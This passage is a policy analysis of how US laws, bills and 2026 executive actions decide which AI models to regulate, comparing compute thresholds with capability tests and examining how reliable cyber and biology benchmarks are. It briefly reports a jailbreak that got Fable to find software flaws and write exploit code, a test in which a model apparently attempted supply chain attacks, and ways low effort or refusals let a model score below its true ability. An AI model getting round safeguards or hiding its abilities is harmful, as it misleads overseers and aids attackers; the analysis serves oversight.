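Within the regulated class, section 4(a) treats capability much as California does. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies the risk thresholds for deciding whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses each model against them. It must also cover the use of a third party to judge the risk of exceeding the thresholds. Developers would have less freedom than in California, because the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for all these parts. A strict Under Secretary might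 use that power to require particular kinds of threshold, but they would still apply only to models whose training compute had passed 10^26 operations.

Capability matters most in section 8, which covers emergencies. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, and that order lasts up to 45 days in most cases. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. A licensed verifier that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

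An order depends on the Secretary's expert judgement, and no benchmark score triggers one. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the full finding, but only if the department has already published relevant methods. The penalties include fines of up to $10 million a day and prison for wilful violations. Section 8 is still not a capability override, because it applies only to models above the compute threshold. If an American company used 10^25 operations to train a model as good at cyberattacks as GLM-5.3, the Secretary could not use section 8 against it.

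A smaller model can come under an order only if it is derived from a frontier model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order against a frontier model also covers any model made by modifying its weights, and any model trained later "in substantial part" on its outputs or internal representations. The bill sets no minimum compute for these derived models. Ferret would be covered if its developer had distilled it from a suspended teacher after the order. But the order binds only the teacher's developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An unconnected rival that had collected the teacher's outputs before the suspension could continue training.

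Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause, too, covers only frontier models. The government would have no emergency power over smaller models under the act, but it would keep its powers under other laws. It had already used some of those powers in 2026 to single out models by their abilities.

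States could find it harder to fill the gap. Section 9 bars them from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. The section refers to "an AI model" throughout, so it seems to stop states from covering small but dangerous models that the federal act leaves alone. A state could argue that the disclosure and auditing bars don't apply to a law about smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as something only a frontier model can pose. This argument is weaker for incident reporting, because that part of the text refers to safety and security incidents generally. Congress could easily settle the question by limiting the section to frontier models or by stating that it covers other models too.

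### Proposals that bring capability in later

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which senators introduced in December 2024, came closer to a capability criterion. Its definition of covered models still required high compute, but the bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes to that definition at least every two years, and to base them on models' capabilities to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. If efficiency gains had made 10^25 operations enough to build a dangerous model, the Secretary could have recommended a definition that ignored compute.

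The bill labelled this clause "alternate definition", but a recommendation would have had no legal effect until Congress acted on it. Two years is also a long wait when open models follow closed ones within months. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after its introduction.

For models already in the class, the same bill would have used capability tests to inform decisions about release. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation for developers to run before release. The evaluation would have compared the threat a person could create with the model's help to the threat they could create without it. The office could then have reviewed the results for up to 90 days and forbidden the release of a model with insufficient safeguards. The bill's sponsors evidently thought that tests could be good enough to keep a model off the market, but they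 did not use them to decide which models to test.

Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could act first and defend the order in court later. The draft also did not include licences for evaluators, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. After objections to the draft's wording on state laws, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

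Michigan's HB 4668 would reach smaller models based on spending. According to CSIS, it would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on models in total over the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. The $5 million threshold would catch many models well below 10^26, including harmless ones, but would probably miss Ferret, at roughly $3.5 million to $5 million. CSIS suggests replacing that threshold with the clause California abandoned. In June 2026, CSIS judged the bill far from final approval and noted that its coverage of cheap models might be dropped, as happened in New York. Massachusetts's S. 2630, also pending then, uses California's definition. CSIS's comparison includes no current US bill with a capability override.

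The texts differ more in who can change the compute threshold than in the threshold itself:

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice that may propose capability criteria |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | The legislature, though a regulator makes rules under the act |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |
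| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 | An Under Secretary, upwards only; otherwise Congress |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (defunct) | 10^26 | Congress, with capability-based advice every two years |

### The case for compute alone

The main legal argument for keeping capability out of the definition is that a compute threshold alone gives small firms certainty. A start-up that has spent $2 million on chips knows, and can tell its investors, that it has not reached 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $70 million. It doesn't need to hire a lawyer or run a test to find out. If the law also covered any model with "dangerous capabilities", the start-up could be breaking it without knowing, and it might avoid useful work on biology or computer security to be safe.

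This objection is strong against a criterion that applies automatically, like SB 1047's early comparison with a reference model, but much weaker against designation by an authority. Under designation, a company has no extra duties until the authority notifies it, and the law can then give it time to comply. A company with a very capable small model, and its investors, might still fear designation, but the company would not have to guess whether it was already breaking the law.

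Compute definitions are also somewhat unclear. The Illinois and federal texts count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A small company that fine-tunes someone else's open model might be unsure whether the original run counts towards its own total. The trade associations asked California to clarify who is responsible once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified a model. Legislators could answer such questions in a sentence or two, but a developer cannot learn what its model can do from the wording of a statute.

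A related complaint is that a capability criterion makes companies test their models to find out whether they have to test them. A serious evaluation for biological or cyber risk needs specialists, and most small developers would pay for one only to learn that the law did not apply to them. The Center for AI Policy's low compute filter and Hobbhahn and colleagues' cheap first benchmark would both reduce the cost considerably, but either could miss a model with one narrow, dangerous skill. An authority could spare small firms the cost by doing the testing itself, if it had the staff and access to the models.

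A compute threshold also leaves officials less room for favouritism, because it is the same for every company. An official who can pick out individual models might go easy on an ally or punish a critic. Obernolte's bill guards against this in several places. It requires written findings for a final emergency order and stops the President from bypassing section 8.

Yet the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce shut down a leading company's best model for months based on a judgement about what it might do. Letting the Secretary require a smaller company to publish a safety framework would be far milder. Supporters of the bill could reply that emergency orders could affect only a handful of companies, which can afford good lawyers, while a general power of designation could affect thousands. That is a reason to limit the power, and section 8 already contains suitable limits: a defined harm,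 a written explanation, an expiry date and a right to a hearing. If Congress extended section 8, and the definition of catastrophic risk it depends on, to all foundation models, the bill would have a capability override for emergencies. Companies below 10^26 would still have no routine duties, and they would not need to test their models to confirm this.

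## How did the US government single out models by capability in 2026?

While Congress and the states were using compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate, the executive branch began to single out individual models for their capabilities. In the summer of 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market for over two weeks, persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its own, and set up a classified test to decide which models should get early review. It did this without a new statute and announced no compute threshold.

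The trigger was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the administration's change of course to that announcement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates the June version, Mythos 5, above every other model at this work and above all but the most skilled human experts. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers can use them, so the government wanted to use such models as well as restrain them.

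### The order of June 2

Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar order in May and signed the final version less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. The signed order allows 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

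The White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a class called "covered frontier model" but leaves officials to decide which models belong to it. Section 3(a) gives several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model should receive the designation. The Director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

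Those words most naturally refer to the choice of threshold. Section 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, but doesn't name the official who decides. The NSA Director probably makes that decision too, since the NSA will have the results.

The order sets no minimum for compute, cost or parameter count, and despite the word "frontier" it doesn't require a model to be among the best overall. It could therefore cover Ferret, the invented low-compute model that is very good only at finding software flaws. But the order tests only cyber skills, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a bioweapon unless that model was also good at attacking computers.

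A developer whose model is covered can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The public could wait longer, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from public release as news reports often say. Under the order, officials should also help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for their own defence, where appropriate.

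All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, the order creates a higher tier that has a capability criterion but no compulsory duties.

The order combines a general description with benchmarks that the NSA can change without a public rulemaking, so the benchmarks can keep up with new models. But a developer can't look up the current test or the result that would put its model in the higher tier. The order only tells officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

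### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It put Fable, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and limited Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

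According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Reuters obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in general terms that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The essay finds the legal basis odd because the main rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

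It is also doubtful that answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

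Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. But if its results are right, the abilities that Amazon demonstrated can't explain why Commerce restricted these two models and not the others. Officials may have feared that a better jailbreak would give Fable's users the full abilities of Mythos. That would be a coherent reason, based on what the underlying model could do and doubts about its safeguards. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found the motive hard to determine and objected that the decision rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold.

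The controls ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter that day, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

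By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why they were grounds for a worldwide shutdown.

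Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, a large amount of computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside official evaluators.

Safeguards mattered much more in this case than they do under most laws with a capability criterion. Under Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act, safeguards don't take a model out of the higher class. Fable's new classifier, which was separate from the model, helped get Fable back on sale without changing its underlying abilities. It makes sense to use ability to choose which models to examine and safeguards to decide which to release. But Commerce never published the standard that Fable failed on June 12 and met on June 30.

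### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this change. It also says this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the process as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

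The announcement does not give the government's reason for the request, but it contains some clues. On ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, Sol, the strongest model in the series, was competitive with the April preview of Mythos while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged the model to be below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. The company still chose stronger safeguards and a phased release, arguing that no benchmark threshold can capture every way people may use a model.

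The government cannot have applied the order's threshold unless it had finished one early, because the 60 days for developing the test ran until August 1. OpenAI also said it was still helping the administration develop the framework. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on July 8. The general release followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

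### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration completed its voluntary framework by the deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking and, as Axios reads it, the threshold, but not the framework, so observers had expected to see at least the framework. A White House official replied that the administration would not necessarily broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified."

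Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies attended a meeting on August 4. It quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

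Smaller laboratories had a more practical complaint. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Ferret's developer, for instance, could ask the government whether its model is covered, but if it was not at the meetings, it would have to ask without knowing the terms, which a larger rival might have known for months.

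The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticized the secrecy, pointing out that the public would learn neither the evaluation criteria nor the identity of the trusted partners. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

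Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and a detailed list of worrying attacks might help attackers. But the administration has also withheld the kinds of ability that count, the level of skill that matters and the steps of a review, all of which it could describe without releasing any tasks. The EU's Annex XIII describes some of these things, but not the level of skill.

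### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the title doesn't refer to a separate tier for exceptionally capable systems.

The two-page accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) covers companies that train and deploy "frontier models". Mascellino reports no definition of the term, by compute or by capability. In practice, coverage depends on who signed. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work. The monitoring should include biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks,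 so it is broader than the June order's test.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. Those standards could still determine which models the accord covers.

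### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing by secret criteria, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may see it early and when the public may have it. It says that after the action against Anthropic, no leading company could treat a government request as optional, and that OpenAI complied with one two weeks later. It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Its main concern is favouritism, since an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's release while letting a competitor's go ahead.

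The article describes covered frontier models in its own terms, as highly capable, general-purpose, and at least equal to the most advanced models of the day. The order refers only to cyber capabilities. Ferret would fall outside the article's description but could well meet the NSA's threshold.

The administration's answer rests mainly on the order's text, which calls the framework voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. A separate article in Just Security supports this reading, arguing that a president cannot create a permit system without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

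That is a good defence of the order, but Commerce acted against Anthropic under export law, which does require licences. Lutnick also weakened the administration's case when the controls ended by saying that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Fable. The word fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI agreed to the delay and no public evidence shows that officials threatened it, though its executives had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

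Some commentators see the order as a useful start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would first need a government benchmark for dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most affected, want such a system but disagree about its powers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts the order's "voluntary preclearance" with the companies' proposals for compulsory evaluation before release. The government could block a model under Anthropic's proposal, but the evaluator could not under OpenAI's. Anthropic's statement on the day of the shutdown also supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute made the process transparent and fair.

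The Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its release, whereas the European Commission appears to have designated no model below its compute threshold in more than a year. Commerce acted this quickly by using a private letter under an existing law, and as far as outsiders can tell, officials relied on one report and their own judgement. A formal capability test would have taken longer, even if the NSA's test had been ready.

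These cases also did not test whether selecting models by capability can find dangerous ones trained with little compute. Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were the best models of two leading companies, and a compute threshold would probably have covered them too. The one possible exception is 3.5 Flash Cyber, since Flash is Google's cheaper line, but Google may have offered that model without being asked. GLM-5.3, the clearest example of a dangerous model with modest training compute, came from a Chinese company that published the weights, so an American export letter could not have withdrawn it.

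The secrecy also leaves the dispute over Fable unresolved. If Commerce had published a criterion, outside researchers could have used the Amazon technique to test whether Fable, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 met it. Commerce would have had to explain why it restricted only Fable if all three models met the criterion, and Anthropic's main objection would have failed if only Fable did.

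## Are capability tests reliable enough to trigger legal duties?

A published test would have let outsiders check the decision to restrict Fable. But when a legal duty depends on a test score, an error that hardly matters in a research paper can halt a training run or exempt a dangerous model from the duty.

### The 80% rule after two years

No agency ever applied the Center for AI Policy's rule that a score of 80% on any listed benchmark makes a model high-concern, but developers have since published enough scores to show how it would have classified models. Mowshowitz doesn't name the listed benchmarks, so the comparison below assumes they are three that developers commonly reported in 2024: MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming) and MATH (mathematics). The scores are the developers' own, except for DeepSeek-V3's HumanEval and MATH scores, which come from the study by Hobbhahn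 and colleagues. The compute figures use the rule of thumb.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HumanEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 82.0% | 81.7% | 50.4% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | 88.4% | 66.2% (hardest level only) |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 76.9% | 87.8% | 89.0% |

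Meta released Llama 3 70B nine days after the Center announced its bill. The bill exempted existing systems, but a model with these scores released just after it took effect would immediately have been high-concern. Gemma 3 27B, which Google built to run on a single chip, would also have been high-concern. Its final training run cost about $1.6 million at Heim and Koessler's rates. Neither model was much use to a serious attacker, if Fasano and colleagues are right that no model could build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish before spring 2026.

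Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, is the only one of the four that scored above 80% on all three tests. The rule would have missed it, because the duty to test starts at 10^24 FLOP and Microsoft trained it with less.

By late 2026, an ordinary new language model scores above 80% on at least one of these tests. If the list stayed the same, almost every new language model above 10^24 FLOP would therefore be high-concern and every model below it low-concern. The capability criterion would have become a very low compute threshold.

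Tests written to replace outdated ones also become outdated quickly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* from questions that people find easy. They wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one current model got wrong. By November, the best of 18 models answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The annual review of thresholds proposed in the Center's bill could therefore be too infrequent to keep up.

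Tests of dangerous abilities also become too easy for new models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench at release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models broke into it on their first try. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive wrote, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

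Once every model passes a general benchmark such as MMLU, a pass no longer singles out anything a regulator cares about. A test of a dangerous skill can still work as a legal trigger when every leading model passes it. If they can all break into a hardened network, a law about cyberattacks should cover them all. The test can't show which of those models is more dangerous, so a law with a further tier above would need a harder test for that tier. The original test goes out of date as a trigger only when defences improve enough to make the skill harmless.

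### Luck near the line

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample of the same difficulty would give a slightly different score. Take a model whose true score is 79%, meaning that it would get 79% right if it answered every question the test's makers might have written. On a test of 200 questions it gets 158 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.79 × 0.21) ≈ 5.8 questions.

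If a law placed models in a higher tier for scoring at least 80% on a 200-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 79% would belong below the line. It would still have about a 40% chance of getting the 160 correct answers needed to reach it (using a normal approximation with a continuity correction). Some well-known benchmarks are even shorter, such as GPQA Diamond with 198 questions and HumanEval with 164.

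Because the Center's rule applies if a model reaches the threshold on any test, each added test gives the model another chance to reach it by luck. Suppose a model has the same true score on five tests of 200 questions each. Its chance of scoring at least 80% on one or more of them is 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is its chance of doing so on a single test.

| True score | Chance of 80% on one test | Chance of 80% on at least one of five |
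|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 26% |
| 79% | 40% | 92% |
| 81% | 68% | Over 99% |

The bill also required monthly testing. If the agency supplied fresh questions each time, a model whose true score stayed at 75% would have about an even chance of reaching 80% on at least one test within a year. Reusing the same questions would remove most of that risk but give them more time to leak.

The "any" rule has the advantage that it almost never misses a model that is truly above the line on all five tests, while a single test would miss a model at 81% about a third of the time. A legislature that worries more about missing a model with weapons capabilities than about requiring unnecessary paperwork might accept the extra false positives. They are harder to accept when the consequence is a halt to training while an agency takes up to 60 days to decide on a permit.

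Longer tests reduce false passes, but slowly. With 1,000 questions, the model at 79% still has a 23% chance of reaching 80%. A second test on fresh questions helps more with models well below the threshold. If a benchmark counted only when the model passed it twice, the 26% in the table would fall to under 2%.

Regulators can allow for chance error by setting the pass mark below or above the capability threshold. On a 200-question test, a model whose true score is 80% would fall below a pass mark of 75% only 3% or 4% of the time, and would reach a pass mark of 85% by luck about 4% of the time. The lower mark suits a light duty, such as sending the model for further tests, and the higher one suits an order to stop.

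The problem is worse for tests that imitate a real attack, because each attempt is long and testers make few of them. The Last Ones, an older AISI test network, takes 32 steps to overcome. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. The difference could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

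Government testers already have ways to handle uncertainty in test scores. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives ExploitBench scores with 95% confidence intervals. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. A legal rule should set that stopping point in advance. Otherwise, a developer who wants a score below the legal threshold, or a hostile official who wants one above it, could stop testing as soon as they got it.

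### Exam scores and real harm

A precise score may still measure the wrong thing. Regulators want to know whether a model can help someone do serious damage, but general benchmarks mostly measure how knowledgeable and clever it is. The two are related, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks the ability to attack networks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. General scores can therefore help identify which models to examine, but Ferret, the invented specialist in finding software flaws, would get unremarkable ones.

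Tests aimed at one danger do better, though they can still miss part of it. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a flaw it is given into an attack. Ferret finds flaws but has no special ability to exploit them, so it might score poorly on ExploitBench while giving a skilled criminal flaws they couldn't find themselves.

The difficulty ratings on such tests can also be unreliable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results for challenges on real software and hardware at four difficulty levels. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved a challenge at the top level. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so a law that raised a model's tier for solving hard tasks would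 depend on labels that may not match how difficult the tasks are for models.

Biology offers direct evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn techniques that together resemble the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, where leading models outperform experts.

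Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But participants with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

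The trial was too small for its main result to prove that high benchmark scores are a false alarm. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main outcome, the data were consistent with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the likely benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, again with a wide range. The trial also used 2025 models and recruited beginners, and someone with a biology degree might have benefited much more from the same answers.

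The trial weakens the case for a rule that treats a biology benchmark as a measure of help to novices. A trial would be too slow to serve as the trigger itself, since this one took 39 laboratory sessions and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended. But a regulator could run trials every year or two to learn which quick tests predict real help, and list only those tests in the rule.

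Cyber tests can resemble the real harm much more closely, because a simulated network runs on the same kinds of software as a real one. AISI built one such network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it did not contain a weak path for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

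Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in a row, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a one in twenty chance of achieving that. General benchmarks rarely separate one generation of models from the next so clearly. AISI tested the newer model in four days, before its public release, so a test of this quality can be quick enough for a law that applies before release.

The conditions of the test limit what the result shows about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards shouldn't trouble a court, since laws with a capability criterion usually concern what a model could do without them. The lack of a security team matters more, because a real company might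 have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours. The result therefore supports a finding that the model can defeat a network's built-in protection, but it is weaker evidence that the model can defeat a network that a security team is watching.

The set-up error would probably have caused the most legal trouble. AISI has said that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models, which OpenAI had no reason to contest. A company facing a halt or a fine would argue that the error invalidated the test, and the agency would have to repeat it or show that the head start made no difference. A statute can plan for this by letting the agency impose temporary precautions during a retest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the institute expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, nobody knows which of OpenAI's rivals would also meet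 the threshold.

### Why a low score proves little

Breaking into a network during a test shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may not have drawn out its best performance. Elicitation, the effort put into drawing out that performance, can change a score as much as a new generation of models does.

Kelly and colleagues tested how scores change with the length of time a model may reason before it answers. On their strictest measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% to 67.6%. Neither increase required changing the model's parameters. If a rule had set the threshold at 80% without specifying the effort setting, Google could have run Gemini 4 Carbon at low effort, reported the result honestly and stayed in the lower tier.

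Refusals lower scores too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, on harmless questions, and those refusals alone lowered its score by 4.4 points. A test about weapons would prompt far more refusals, so a model could score low by refusing while keeping all its dangerous abilities.

Test results also depend on the tools a model can use. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model on its own "materially understates the risk", because attackers use it with software that lets it scan networks, run code and recover from mistakes. The point is sound, although Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in alarming its readers.

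AISI deals with part of the problem by plotting the steps that a model completes on The Last Ones against the tokens it has used, up to 100 million per attempt. This curve is more useful to a regulator than a single score because, if it is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not reached the model's limit. AISI used a budget of only 2.5 million tokens to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can finish with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two honest testers using these different budgets could easily disagree about a model's tier.

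A law could require developers to test models with safeguards off, with the tools an attacker would have, at the highest reasoning effort available to customers, and up to a stated budget for each attempt. The budget would work best as a sum of money. A token limit would soon look too low, but $1,000 buys more computation each year as prices fall, for testers and attackers alike, so the standard would keep pace without amendment.

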